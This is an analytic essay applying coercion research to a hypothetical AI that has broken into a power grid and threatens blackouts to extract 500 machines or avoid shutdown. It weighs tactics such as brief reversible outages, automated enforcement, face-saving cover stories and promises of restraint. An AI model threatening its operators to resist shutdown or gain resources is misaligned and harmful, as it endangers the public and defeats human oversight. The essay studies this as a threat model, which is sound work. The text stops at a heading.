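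These results probably make the AI's position look stronger than it would be. The respondents read that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was switched on, but the company would have no such confirmation. The Russian threat was also arguably deterrence, since NATO only had to refrain from acting. The experiments are therefore weak evidence that automation would help an AI extract computing power.

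Small, reversible steps would help the AI sustain pressure over time. It could cut power to one district for five minutes, restore it, and announce a longer cut for the next day. That would show that it can both cause the harm and stop it, and it could repeat the process with little effort. Even a five-minute outage could endanger someone who depends on medical equipment at home. Each outage would also give the operator's engineers new evidence about where the foothold is, and a slow campaign would give the company more time to shut the AI down.

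Neither technique helps much with deadlines or with how far the target must go. However fast an AI works, it still has to wait for a board to meet or a legislature to vote. Automation suits a demand for computing power better than one for legal protection. A program can count 500 machines and stop when they arrive, but it would have much more trouble judging whether a new law really protects the AI, and the legislature could repeal the law once the program had stopped.

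## Why a target resists a demand to act

A power company may refuse an AI's demand even if the AI gets the deadline and the pressure right. The company must also believe that complying will keep the power on, and it will have to deal with the consequences of having given in.

### Compliance has to buy safety

A threat gives its target no reason to comply if the harm is coming anyway. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling writes that he sometimes tried to keep his children in order with vague warnings about his temper. One child would be half persuaded until another pointed out that "Daddy's mad already", which meant that behaving well could no longer prevent his anger.

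A deterrer has to assure the target that it won't shoot if the target stays back, and it does this by waiting. The promise becomes more credible each day that the target stays back and nobody shoots. A compeller who says "move back a mile" has to promise both not to shoot and not to demand a second mile. Schelling thought this was hard to demonstrate in advance without a long record of keeping one's word. For instance, once the missiles had left Cuba, the Americans might have decided they wanted the anti-aircraft batteries out too.

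Thomas Schelling remarked that even ordinary blackmailers have trouble giving credible assurances when they want something done. A blackmailer who sells back a compromising photograph may have kept a copy. Similarly, if an AI threatens a power grid to make a company hand over 500 machines, it still has access to the grid after the company complies, and it may have a second way in that nobody has found. The company has less reason to comply if it can't be sure that doing so will end the threat.

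The political scientist Reid Pauly has built a theory of coercion around this problem. The Watson Institute's *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024) summarises his article of the same name, which criticises most explanations of coercion for considering only how believable and severe the threat is. Governments also tend to focus on threats. In *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to his 2025 book, Pauly counted about thirteen times as many threats as assurances in American national security strategies published since 1987.

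Such an assurance is narrower than a general promise of goodwill. The Toda Peace Institute's *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* notes that the coercer is not claiming to mean well. Yoder's *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (2026) describes ordinary reassurance as an attempt to signal that two sides' goals are compatible. An AI that fills its message with friendly sentiments offers that kind of reassurance, but the company needs to know what will happen at noon on Friday if the machines arrive.

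Pauly's "assurance dilemma" is that the steps a coercer takes to make its threat more believable tend to make the target doubt its promise to hold back in return for compliance. If an AI caused a five-minute blackout to show that it can cut the power, it would also show that it will endanger people to get its way, so the target would have less reason to trust its restraint. Max Abrahms found a similar problem among terrorists. People tend to infer extreme aims from extreme methods, so they doubt that concessions will satisfy the terrorists.

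Pauly gives three reasons why a target may expect punishment even if it complies, and each has a counterpart in the grid case:

- **Several demands can rest on one threat.** South Africa's white government believed that giving way over nuclear weapons would bring no relief from sanctions, because it was also under pressure to end apartheid. An AI that wants computing power, passwords and legal protection could use the same foothold for all of them.
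- **Somebody else may carry out the punishment.** Iran had to consider Israel, which took no part in the negotiations over its nuclear programme and could have attacked on its own. A company might satisfy one AI and then hear from another copy, or from a person who has learned about the foothold.
- **The concession may reveal something.** A government that admits to a secret weapons programme gives its enemies a new reason to attack. A company that produces 500 spare machines overnight has told the AI that it had them.

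A target that stops believing compliance will help may stop complying, as Iraq did in the 1990s. Saddam Hussein's government let inspectors in and destroyed its banned weapons programmes, but never fully disclosed them. Over the decade, its leaders concluded that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions. Saddam told his advisers that they could have sanctions with inspectors or without them, and he chose the latter.

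In 2003 the United States and Britain privately showed Muammar Qaddafi's government in Libya the intelligence they had gathered about its nuclear purchases. This let Libya admit to the purchases without telling the two governments much they did not know, and Qaddafi gave up its nuclear programme. In 2011 British and American aircraft helped to overthrow him, and North Korean officials have cited his fate as a reason not to make the same bargain.

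In *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of his book, Pauly extends the argument to Japan in 1941. After the United States cut off Japan's oil, Japan offered concessions. President Roosevelt responded by adding conditions in September and ten more demands in November. On Pauly's reading, Japanese leaders decided the embargo would continue whatever they did. He grants that no theory of coercion fully explains the attack that followed.

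A sincere coercer can also lose control of the punishment. In 1940 a German commander outside Rotterdam threatened to bomb the city and prepared a raid to make the threat believable. The city was surrendering, but his order to halt reached the air base too late, and the bombers dropped sixty tons of explosives. The AI's automatic program could fail in the same way, for example if the company delivered the machines under an account name that the program did not recognise.

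Assurance can also help a demand succeed. President Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba during the Cuban missile crisis, which popular accounts describe as a contest of nerve that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, lost. Soviet archives indicate that Khrushchev was preparing to accept that promise even without the secret deal to remove American missiles from Turkey. Pauly concludes that the promise mattered more than the missile deal.

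Cases like these can be interpreted in other ways, so an experiment is useful. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, asked 1,028 Americans to imagine that China demanded recognition of its claim to islands administered by Japan. They varied which country was stronger in the region and whether China had kept an earlier territorial bargain with Vietnam or gone back to demand more.

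Greater strength made China's threat more believable and its assurance less believable, though the effect on the assurance was only about half as large. A record of restraint made the assurance more believable without weakening the threat, and it made respondents about 13% less willing to resist. Extra strength helped China on balance, but the typical respondent thought China was only about as likely as not to carry out its threat, which left plenty of room for the threat to become more convincing. Cebul and colleagues suggest that more strength might mainly damage the assurance when the target already believes the threat.

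That is probably the company's position once the operator has confirmed the foothold. The AI also lacks anything like China's bargain with Vietnam. The company could look at how the AI behaved in smaller dealings, but a record of keeping its word is weak evidence if people were watching and it had little to gain by cheating.

Andrew Kydd and Roseanne McManus give assurances a more limited role. In their model in *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, threats are useful in a wide range of disputes, while assurances are necessary only where war would break out without them. A coercer may not need to promise restraint if its target already expects it, but a company probably would not expect it from an AI that has broken into a power grid.

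### What yielding invites

According to Sechser, the political scientist Barry Posen argued that giving in to a compellent threat, unlike giving in to a deterrent one, invites further predation. A company that leaves its AI running may never have meant to shut it down, so the AI learns little from the company's restraint. If the company hands over 500 machines, the AI gains those machines and learns that the company will give in to threats, and roughly how much it will give up.

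Concern for reputation helps to explain why strong states often fail to compel weak ones. Sechser (2010) argued in *Goliath's Curse* that a weak target considers how much giving in would damage its reputation. The coercer could make up for that damage by demanding less or by offering something in return. But a strong coercer is more likely to underestimate the damage and offer too little.

Sechser's example in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* is the Soviet Union's attempt to get territory from Finland in 1939. Stalin wanted bases and islands to protect Leningrad from a German attack. Sechser describes Soviet negotiators pointing at a map and repeatedly asking whether the Finns would perhaps give up this island. The Finns saw that the question was meant to find their breaking point and refused to go along with it. Stalin had chances to accept less, but he expected to win a war easily. Perhaps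 127,000 Soviets died in the war, and Finland lost more territory than Stalin had first demanded.

Sechser draws two conclusions from a simple model in which a coercer picks a demand and the target either accepts it or fights. A more powerful coercer is tempted to demand more, which makes refusal more likely. A coercer that thinks its target is stubborn demands less, so coercion may succeed more often against stubborn targets than against weak-willed ones. An AI that is very sure of its foothold might therefore demand 5,000 machines and be refused by a company that would have given up 500.

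Some evidence suggests that targets consider future demands when deciding whether to give in. *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining* (Sechser 2018) examined more than 200 coercive threats and found that states give in more readily when they do not expect further challenges. A company has good reason to expect another challenge from an AI that will still have the same access next week.

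Scholars disagree about why the prospect of more demands makes targets refuse. Sechser argues that targets want to look tough to discourage the next demand. Cebul and colleagues think the reason is simpler. A target that expects more demands whether or not it gives in may as well keep what it has for now. Pauly also doubts that reputation was the main concern in Iraq and Libya, because both leaders made concessions after learning how much their enemies already knew, and a leader worried about looking weak would have had no reason to wait for that information.

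The company should care which explanation is right, because refusing does more than save the 500 machines if it also discourages the AI from trying again. If the AI will try again anyway, refusing saves only the machines, and the company should use the time it gains to get the AI out of the grid.

Criminals would also read about the company's concession, and developers might train future AI models on published accounts of it. Nobody knows how much difference that would make.

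### Pride and loss

Robert Art, another political scientist whom Sechser quotes, wrote that compellence "more directly engages the passions of the target state" because it brings pain and humiliation.

Schelling made a less emotional version of the same argument. Giving in to a compellent threat is conspicuous because the target has to do something it was plainly not about to do. China never had to admit that American threats kept it away from Quemoy, a small island off its coast held by its Nationalist rivals. But the Soviet government could hardly claim that it had been about to take its missiles out of Cuba anyway.

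Pressure can make a demand more damaging to accept. The American secretary of state John Foster Dulles used to say that the United States had no vital interest in Quemoy but that leaving it under duress would do the country too much harm. Schelling suspected that nearly everyone in America would have been relieved if an earthquake had sunk the island.

If the AI writes "Leave me running", the managers can comply and tell themselves, perhaps truthfully, that they had not decided whether to shut it down. Handing over 500 machines is harder to explain away, because it involves engineers, accountants and very likely the board. Schelling noted that a vague or private demand can be less embarrassing to meet, since outsiders cannot easily recognise the concession. An AI could exploit this by suggesting that the company record the machines as part of a research project, which would let the managers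 save face. A demand that comes with a cover story deserves extra suspicion, because the grid operator and the authorities might never find out about the concession.

No one knows whether people would find it more humiliating to yield to an AI than to another person. Some companies seem able to treat extortion as a business expense.

The last explanation is psychological. Sechser credits James Davis and Gary Schaub with the argument that compellence is harder because people dislike losing what they have more than they like gaining something of the same value. To comply with a compellent demand, a target usually has to give up something it already has, whereas to comply with a deterrent threat it usually only has to forgo a possible gain.

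Loss aversion applies to the blackout as well as to anything the target gives up by complying. Suppose people count losses double. Under a compellent threat, the target must give something up to comply, so both losses count double, and the target is as hard to persuade as one that weighs gains and losses equally. Under a deterrent threat, the target can comply without giving up anything it has, so only the blackout counts double, and the target is easier to persuade. On this reckoning, loss aversion widens the gap between compellence and deterrence mostly by making deterrence easier.

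People also gamble to avoid a certain loss, which works against compellence. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between losing 3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of losing 4,000. The gamble has a larger expected loss, 3,200, yet 92% preferred it. A company that must either give up its machines or risk a blackout faces a similar choice. However, Cebul and colleagues cite research in which experienced decision-makers were less inclined to take risks to avoid losses, so the company's directors may be less likely to gamble than the average person.

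How strongly the managers resist an AI's demand depends a lot on what they regard as already theirs. If they take their control over the AI for granted, even "Leave me running" may feel to them like a demand to give something up.

### The reasons in one sum

The earlier condition for giving in left out what compliance might invite later. Adding it requires some new letters. Let r be the chance of the harm if the target refuses and c the chance if it complies (these were p and q before). H is still the harm and C the price of complying, including any humiliation. From here on, q is the chance that compliance leads to a further demand, and F is what that demand would cost. The target complies if

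(r − c) × H > C + q × F.

If the target complies, the left side is how much safer it becomes, and the right side is everything it loses. The table sets H at 20, C at 1 and F at 5. All the numbers are invented, and C is the same throughout, so any difference comes only from the probabilities.

| Threat | r | c | q | Safety bought | Full cost | Target's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrent | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 5 | 1.5 | Complies |
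| Compellent | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.4 | 2 | 3 | Refuses |
| Compellent, better assurance | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 3 | Complies |
| Compellent, stronger threat but weaker assurance | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 3 | Refuses |

In the compellent case, r is lower because the coercer has to act first and may not dare. c is higher because the target has less reason to trust the promise, and q is higher because giving in shows that threats work. With these numbers, the target refuses when all three change, but it would still comply if only r and c changed, by 2 to 1.5, or if only q changed, by 5 to 3.

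In the third row, the coercer cuts the chance of harm after compliance from 10% to 2% without making its threat any more frightening, and the target gives in. The last row shows the assurance dilemma. The coercer becomes 50% more likely to carry out its threat, but this also makes its promise to spare a compliant target less believable, and the target still refuses.

The sum assumes that refusing brings no further demands. If another demand would come anyway, q should include only the extra chance that compliance adds. The sum also compares the options by their average outcomes, which the people in Kahneman and Tversky's experiment did not do. Finally, it treats r as fixed, although the company could lower it by finding and closing the foothold.

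### Can an AI make a promise worth anything?

To bring c and q down, the AI has to persuade the company that it will keep its word. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people should not count on an AI to do so. It considers a bargain in which an AI that people could still shut down asks them to let it grow into a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, and promises to use much of its power for their benefit.

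The argument is that people keep promises because they evolved a general distaste for cheating. A good reputation is useful to anyone who makes many deals, but its benefits lie far in the future, and this distaste was easier to evolve than the foresight to pursue them. AI training is a different process and is unlikely to produce the same distaste. An AI without it would need a practical reason to keep its word, and a superintelligence that nobody could punish would have none.

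Even if an AI could bind itself to a promise, people could not tell it from one that was lying or was wrong about what it would later do. *If Anyone Builds It* compares them to a buyer who cannot tell a working used car from a broken one. Honest salesmen lose business because of dishonest ones, and more promises from either do not help. The AI could offer tools for inspecting its mind, but people would then have to trust the tools.

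Parties that can inspect each other can cooperate. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote a program called FairBot that cooperates with another program only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Any two FairBots cooperate, even if their code differs. But people cannot inspect an AI this way, let alone the more capable system it may become.

Other researchers think deals with AIs are worth trying. In *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris propose that, while misaligned AIs are still too weak to seize power, developers pay them to cooperate, for example by admitting that they are misaligned. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein would go further and give AIs the right to own property and make contracts, so that both sides would have future trade to lose.

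The two camps disagree less than they seem to. *If Anyone Builds It* concedes that weaker AIs may keep deals, especially if developers have trained them to talk like honourable people. But it doubts that such a promise would bind a much smarter successor, just as most adults do not feel bound by promises they made at age four.

Under a threat to the grid, the company also has to act first. It hands over the machines and then has to trust the AI not to cause a blackout for as long as the AI has access. When a developer pays an AI for a confession, the AI can confess first and be paid later, so most of the trust has to come from the AI. Evidence that AIs make good partners in that kind of deal would be little help in predicting whether an AI would keep its word after threatening the grid.

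To apply their argument to the grid, the pessimists would need to show that it holds for an AI that still depends on the company's electricity and repairs, or that the concession would end this dependence. Five hundred machines in the company's own building might not end it, but a copy of the AI on somebody else's machines probably would, and the AI's earlier promises should then count for little. The optimists would need to show that people can check whether an AI has done its part, and that its promises also bind its copies and later versions. It would help their case if AIs kept promises that went against their own interests, even after getting what they were promised in return, in tests where they believed nobody could catch or punish them.

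The AI might try to avoid the question of trust by making a threat that compliance would weaken. Pauly gives an example from 2016, when President Erdoğan of Turkey threatened to send Syrian refugees into Europe unless the European Union paid for their care. The money would house the refugees in Turkey, so paying it made the threat harder to carry out. Giving the AI computing power would not make a blackout harder for it to cause, and would probably make it easier.

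The nearest equivalent would be for the AI to trade away its foothold. As the machines arrived, it could show the grid operator how it got in, and the operator could close that route and confirm that it was closed. This would be a real assurance, although it could not rule out a second route. But the AI would lose its protection against being shut down and would have to trust the company. *If Anyone Builds It* holds that people should not make promises to AIs that they do not intend to keep, but the AI could hardly rely on every company to agree. Exchanging a few machines for one route at a time would reduce the risk to each side, but whoever moves second in the last exchange could still cheat.

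A demand to be left running requires much less trust from the company. While the AI can run only on the company's machines, causing a blackout would invite the shutdown it wants to avoid, so the company can rely on the AI's interests without believing its promises. But if the AI copies itself to other machines while it is left running, it will still be able to cause a blackout and will have much less to lose by doing so.

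## What the record of state crises shows

The arguments so far explain why compellence might be harder than deterrence. Whether it has been harder in practice depends on how often governments have given in to each kind of threat, but scholars have studied deterrence far more than compellence. Sechser searched for security articles in political science journals from 1960 to 2006 and found 152 with "deterrence" or "deterrent" in the title and four with "compellence" or "compellent".

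### 210 compellent threats

Sechser's dataset contains 210 compellent threats from 1918 to 2001. In each, one government demanded a material change from another and threatened military force if it refused. Sechser left out threats against rebels and terrorists, threats between countries already at war, and demands that a government only hinted at. He included bluffs, as well as ultimatums that the coercer hoped the target would reject, because the target might not have known the coercer's intentions at the time.

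States made an average of 2.5 threats a year, but far more in the late 1930s, when Germany and Japan made repeated demands. Most targets were minor powers, and more than half of the threats involved territory.

The target complied in full, meaning that it met the main substance of the demand, in 87 of the 210 cases (41.4%). Sechser counted partial compliance as failure, as well as cases where the coercer took what it wanted by force, as the United States and its allies did in Kuwait in 1991. He also did not credit a threat if the target did what the coercer wanted later and for other reasons. For example, Iran released its American embassy hostages in 1981, after the American threat of force had faded.

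The success rate depends on these rules. *Standoffs*, a chapter on nuclear weapons by Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, uses the same threats but counts a success only if the coercer got everything it demanded without using force, which gives a rate of a little over 30%. The rate also depends on the period. Dziubinski (2004) found in *Compellence* that governments made compellent threats about as often after the Second World War as before it, but succeeded much less often.

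Sechser also compared success rates for different kinds of coercer:

| Coercer | Threats | Full compliance | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made a show of force | 162 | 81 | 50.0% |
| Made no show of force | 48 | 6 | 12.5% |
| Spent more on its military than the target | 163 | 59 | 36.2% |
| Did not spend more | 47 | 28 | 59.6% |
| Had nuclear weapons when the target had none | 33 | 6 | 18.2% |
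| Had no such advantage | 177 | 81 | 45.8% |

These are simple associations, and the groups may differ in other ways. A government that moves troops may have been more serious from the start, so the 50.0% is not evidence that an AI could quadruple its chances by causing a five-minute blackout. A weak state probably threatens a stronger one only when it has an unusually good reason to expect success. A strong state can risk making a threat that fails, and it may also demand too much because it underestimates how much giving in would damage the target's reputation.

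*Standoffs* estimates that, with other factors held constant, a coercer's chance of success was 41% without nuclear weapons and 29% with them, but the difference was not statistically significant. It is therefore safer to conclude that nuclear weapons do not help with compellence than that they hinder it.

Sechser and Fuhrmann found little evidence for one possible explanation, that nuclear-armed states make harder demands. About 51% of nuclear-armed states' demands concerned territory or leadership, compared with 72% for other states. In 1968 the United States could not get North Korea to return the captured spy ship *Pueblo*, although returning it would have been a minor concession.

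Sechser and Fuhrmann think compellent nuclear threats are hard to believe because carrying them out would usually harm the coercer more than its demand is worth. They add that states making deterrent threats are more likely to think their survival is at stake, which makes a drastic response more credible. The stakes for an AI could differ in the same way. An AI facing permanent shutdown may have little to lose by causing a blackout, while one that only wants 500 more machines could lose everything if the company responded by switching it off. The ability to cause a larger blackout would not remove that difference.

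### How often deterrence has worked

To judge whether compellence is harder than deterrence, Sechser had to compare his 41.4% with two studies of deterrence, because his own collection contains no deterrent threats. Huth had found that deterrent threats worked about 59% of the time, and Vesna Danilovic had found a rate of 50% among great powers. Sechser thought the comparison seemed to confirm that compellence was harder, but called the conclusion tentative.

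The 59% comes from Huth and Russett, who had counted 34 successes in 58 cases by 1988. Their research began with 54 cases from 1900 to 1980 in *What Makes Deterrence Work* (1984). Neither their 58 cases nor Sechser's 210 are a random sample, and the studies did not measure quite the same thing. If they were random samples of deterrent and compellent threats, a gap as large as the one between 59% and 41% would arise by chance only about one time in fifty.

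Huth and Russett studied threats made to protect another country. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling remarks that nobody seems to doubt that American troops would defend California, but that he has heard Frenchmen doubt that they would defend France. A threat made in self-defence, such as an AI's threat to prevent its own shutdown, should be easier to believe, so 59% may be too low for deterrence in general.

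The studies also handle compromises differently. In calculating his success rate, Sechser counts a threat as a failure if the target gives up only half of what the coercer demanded. *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence*, which introduced another collection of cases from 1895 to 1985, treats compromise as a midpoint between success and failure. A fair comparison would need the same rule for both kinds of threat.

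Scholars also disagree about which cases to count. Lebow and Stein accepted only ten of Huth and Russett's cases as real attempts at deterrence, and at most two of those as successes. That puts the success rate at no more than 20%, less than half of Sechser's rate for compellence. Which kind of threat appears to work better can therefore depend on whose list of deterrence cases one uses.

Walter Petersen's 1986 study of 135 conflicts covered both deterrent and compellent threats, but accounts of its result differ. By one account, Petersen found that deterring an immediate threat was usually no easier than compelling. According to Sechser, Petersen found that deterrent threats were more likely to succeed.

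Sechser distrusts Petersen's comparison of deterrence and compellence because Petersen counted every war between states as a failed compellent threat. He even counted the 1973 surprise attack on Israel, which Egypt and Syria launched without first making a demand. This rule makes compellence look less successful than it was, so it could explain a finding that deterrence was easier. A finding that deterrence was no easier, even under this rule, would be a real challenge to Schelling.

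Research on American coercion shows how much the size of the demand matters. The Stimson Center's *Military Coercion and US Foreign Policy* (2020) examined more than 100 incidents between 1991 and 2018, including both deterrence and compellence, and found that American efforts failed as often as they succeeded. In *How the United States Can Use Force Short of War* (2020), a Brookings Institution discussion of the study, the moderator quoted its success rates of 92% for American attempts to preserve allies' territory and 17% for attempts to change a regime.

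Those figures fit Schelling's claim, since protecting territory is usually deterrence and removing a government is compellence. But a ruler stands to lose far more by giving up power than by leaving a neighbour alone, and that difference could explain most of the 75-point gap. A request for a few spare machines is also compellence, but it asks for far less than a demand that a dictator step down.

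Melanie Sisson, who co-wrote the study, reported other results relevant to how an AI might make a demand. Specific demands succeeded more often than vague ones. American forces already stationed in a region didn't affect the success rate, but moving in new forces from outside helped. Her co-author Barry Blechman thought this was because an adversary has already taken the permanent forces into account when it decides to make trouble. A company may react similarly to an AI's foothold in its systems if it has known about the foothold for months.

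Other lists of American cases show less success. Cebul and colleagues cite a study by Robert Art and Patrick Cronin of 15 prominent attempts at coercive diplomacy, which found no complete success and more failures than partial successes. Prominent cases may well be the difficult ones, since a government that gives in quickly and quietly attracts less attention from historians.

### The crises that never happened

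A more serious problem is that successful deterrence often leaves no crisis to count. Scholars distinguish general deterrence, which keeps a rival from making a challenge, from immediate deterrence, which is meant to stop a rival that has already made one. As Beardsley and Wilkenfeld (2024) note, general deterrence has already failed when a crisis begins. Huth and Russett's cases and the American study both start at that point, so they leave out rivals who considered the likely response and decided against a challenge.

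Rivals that do start a crisis also tend to be unusually motivated. *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (Fearon 2002) argues that governments decide whether to enter a crisis according to how strongly they expect the other side to resist. A leader who makes a threat and then backs down may lose support at home, so a government that only wants an easy gain will avoid challenging an opponent that looks ready to fight. Another warning is unlikely to stop a government that challenges such an opponent anyway.

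The record of crises can be misleading because it leaves out governments that were deterred before they made a threat. Suppose 100 governments would like to seize part of a small country. Eighty are opportunists and 20 are determined. If the country has a protector that looks firm, the opportunists do nothing and the 20 determined governments make threats. The protector warns them, and five back down, so the record shows only five successes in 20 crises.

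If the protector looks weak, all 100 make threats. When it unexpectedly stands firm, 60 opportunists and the same five determined governments back down.

| Protector | Challenges | Challengers that back down | Recorded success rate | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks firm | 20 | 5 | 25% | 15 |
| Looks weak | 100 | 65 | 65% | 35 |

The weak-looking protector has the higher recorded success rate, although the country suffers more than twice as many attacks.

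Fearon gives two examples. In 1903 Germany used gunships to make Venezuela pay its debts, believing that the United States was very unlikely to interfere. President Theodore Roosevelt sent a large naval force to the Caribbean, and Germany agreed to arbitration, although it is doubtful that Roosevelt would have gone to war. In 1914 Serbia mobilised almost immediately after Austria's ultimatum and plainly meant to resist, but this did not stop Austria because it had already expected Serbia to fight rather than accept.

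Fearon (1994), in *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests*, tested the argument on Huth and Russett's 58 cases. If the argument is right, deterrence should fail more often once a crisis has begun when signs of the defender's commitment, such as an alliance, were visible beforehand. Most of the evidence fitted this prediction, though one variable did not. The argument also helps explain Lebow and Stein's low count. They discarded cases in which the threats did not look serious, which left those in which both sides were most determined and a threat was least likely to work.

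Governments choose when to make compellent threats, and they have little reason to demand something they are sure the target will refuse. Sechser's 41.4% success rate therefore covers only demands that a government thought worth making. The rate for all the demands governments might have made would probably be lower. On the other hand, Sechser's collection also omits cases in which a weak country may have given a powerful neighbour what it wanted before the neighbour threatened it.

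These gaps probably favour Schelling's claim, because general deterrence may succeed every day without anyone recording it. But peace does not prove that deterrence worked, since, as Sechser points out, nobody can be sure whether a government gave up its plans because of a threat or never meant to act. The effect of a compellent threat is easier to see, because a target seldom gives up something valuable by coincidence just when a coercer demands it.

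Fearon's argument suggests that the effect of a threat in the grid case depends on what the company's managers knew when they began to consider shutting the AI down. If they already knew about its foothold and were still inclined to go ahead, they have probably allowed for some risk of a blackout and will learn little from a threat. If they learn about the foothold from the AI's message, the threat is more likely to change their minds.

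A controlled experiment could avoid much of the selection problem. The experimenter would threaten all participants with the same harm and make compliance equally burdensome, but tell some to act and others to refrain. Such experiments seem to be scarce. The two survey experiments described earlier, about China's islands and Russia's automated nuclear threat, each used only one kind of demand. *The Power and Limits of Compellence* (Art and Greenhill, 2018) reviews the literature on compellence and identifies gaps in it, but a review of existing studies cannot provide data on crises that never happened.

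### Cuba in 1962

In the Cuban missile crisis, deterrence failed and compellence then succeeded. In September 1962 President Kennedy publicly warned the Soviet Union not to put offensive missiles in Cuba. Khrushchev had approved the plan months earlier and equipment was already on its way, so the warnings came too late to affect his original decision. He could still have called the ships back, but he went ahead in secret.

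According to Sechser, the Soviet leaders hoped to finish the missile sites before the Americans found them, which would have left Washington with little choice but to accept them. An American spy plane photographed the sites in mid-October, and the Soviet Union faced a confrontation it had hoped to avoid. That may be one reason it backed down. In Fearon's terms, the Soviet Union looks more like Germany in 1903 than Austria in 1914.

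Kennedy's televised address on 22 October contained both kinds of threat. He demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles and announced a naval blockade, which was compellence. He also made a deterrent threat, saying that the United States would treat any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against a country in the Western hemisphere as a Soviet attack, "requiring a full retaliatory response upon the Soviet Union". As *The Art of Commitment* points out, this threat was hard to reconcile with Kennedy's policy of keeping military responses in proportion. Schelling nevertheless thought it "not entirely incredible".

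On the evening of 27 October, the president's brother, Robert Kennedy, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. He said the United States needed a commitment by the next day that the missiles would be removed from Cuba, or it would remove them itself. Sechser considers this the most explicit American threat of the crisis. Robert Kennedy later wrote that he had been stating a fact, not giving an ultimatum.

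Robert Kennedy's deadline was short, but it applied only to the commitment to remove the missiles from Cuba. Khrushchev could announce a decision overnight, and he did so on Moscow radio on 28 October. Dismantling the missiles and shipping them home took about two more weeks, so the Soviet Union could not have complied with a demand to remove them by the next day.

It is less clear how much the deadline changed Khrushchev's mind. Soviet archives indicate that he was already preparing to accept Kennedy's promise not to invade Cuba. If so, the deadline probably hurried his answer more than it changed it. The promise made retreat easier to explain, since he could say that the missiles had been there to protect Cuba and that Cuba was now safe.

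After the settlement, in November, Washington insisted that Soviet bombers leave Cuba too, and kept the blockade in place until Khrushchev agreed. American officials could argue that their original demand had covered the bombers. Even so, the episode gives some support to a target's worry that one concession will lead to another.

Scholars differ on which side made the compellent threat in the Cuban missile crisis. Petersen listed the Soviet Union, because it was trying to change the status quo. Sechser listed the United States, because it demanded that the Soviet Union remove its missiles. The crisis shows that compellence can succeed after deterrence has failed, but one case cannot show how often that happens.

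### How much weight the claim can bear

Schelling's claim deserves some weight, but only as a starting assumption. The arguments for it are good, and the missing cases of general deterrence probably favour it, but the direct comparisons are weak, and Lebow and Stein's count would reverse the result. Schaub's *Deterrence, Compellence, and Prospect Theory* (2004) notes that, in standard rational choice theory, deterrence needs no less pressure than compellence unless an outside factor makes the two situations different. An assessor therefore needs to look for such factors in each case, such as a demand that is too great or a promise that nobody believes.

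Other facts about a threat may be more informative than whether it is compellent or deterrent. Sechser's success rate for compellence is roughly 9 to 18 percentage points below the deterrence rates he compared it with. Within his own collection, the success rates of threats with and without a show of force differ by 37.5 points. These differences do not prove what caused them, but an assessor who knows only that a demand is compellent has little basis for predicting whether it will succeed.

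Without other evidence, it is reasonable to expect that the company would more readily leave the AI running than give it 500 machines. Fairly ordinary evidence should change that estimate. For example, a demand for ten spare machines might well succeed, while a demand not to be shut down might fail if the managers have already decided to accept the risk of a blackout.

Compellence may be harder than deterrence, but governments still complied in full with about two in five of the compellent threats that Sechser counted. That is a good reason not to dismiss an AI's demand for computing power merely because it is compellence, though the figure is not an estimate for AIs, which have no armies and no comparable record.

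## What cyber coercion and ransomware show

An AI that threatened a power grid through the grid's control systems would be using a hacker's methods, so the track record of hackers may be a better guide to its chances of success than that of armies. Governments have seldom won concessions by breaking into their rivals' networks, but criminals who encrypt a company's files often get paid.

### Eleven concessions

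In *Cyber Strategy* (2018), Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness examined 192 cyber episodes between rival states. Only 11 of them (5.7%) produced an observable concession.

In a talk also titled *Cyber Strategy*, Valeriano (2018) said that he and his co-authors counted an operation as successful if the target's behaviour changed in a way that gave the initiator a strategic advantage. Under that definition, the hacking need not have caused the change. The hacking usually accompanied diplomatic pressure, sanctions or military threats, any of which might have mattered more.

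Later versions of the data show even lower rates. In *The Myth of the Cyber Offense*, Valeriano and Jensen (2019) counted 272 operations between 2000 and 2016, 11 of which (4%) seemed to produce even a temporary concession. Most of the 11 were part of long American campaigns against foreign spying, usually Chinese or Russian. The Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* introduced version 2.0 of the dataset, which covers 433 incidents up to 2020. It reported that the share with concessions had fallen from 4.5% to 2.8%. Both percentages work out to about 12 concessions, so the rate fell because hardly any of the roughly 167 added incidents brought one.

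The political scientist Bruce Newsome (2018), in his review of *Cyber Strategy*, called the 5.7% figure misleading because most of these operations were never meant to compel anyone. Spies want to stay hidden, and making a demand would expose them. In version 2.0, 61% of the incidents are espionage. Newsome compared the figure with Max Abrahms's finding that terrorism achieves its political aims only 7% of the time, which he thought people misread in the same way.

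The success rate depends heavily on which operations are counted. Of the 272 operations, only 35 were what the researchers call degradation, meaning attempts to damage or destroy part of a rival's networks or their functions. If all 11 concessions had followed degradation, its success rate would be 31%, compared with 4% for all operations. The 31% is an upper limit rather than an estimate.

For the same reason, the 5.7% is not directly comparable with Sechser's 41.4% for compellent threats. All of his cases involved a demand, whereas the cyber data includes operations without one. The data may also miss some successes, since a government that gave in to a private threat against its power grid would have good reason to keep quiet about it.

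The data is even less informative about deterrence. American intelligence agencies warned in 2023 that if China thought war was imminent, it would consider cyberattacks on American infrastructure, partly to deter American military action. In *Are We Asking Too Much of Cyber?*, Lonergan and Poznansky (2023) doubted that this would work, and thought such attacks were as likely to rally the American public as to divide it. They still wanted the government to prepare, because a failed attempt at coercion can do a lot of damage.

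### Why hackers make poor compellers

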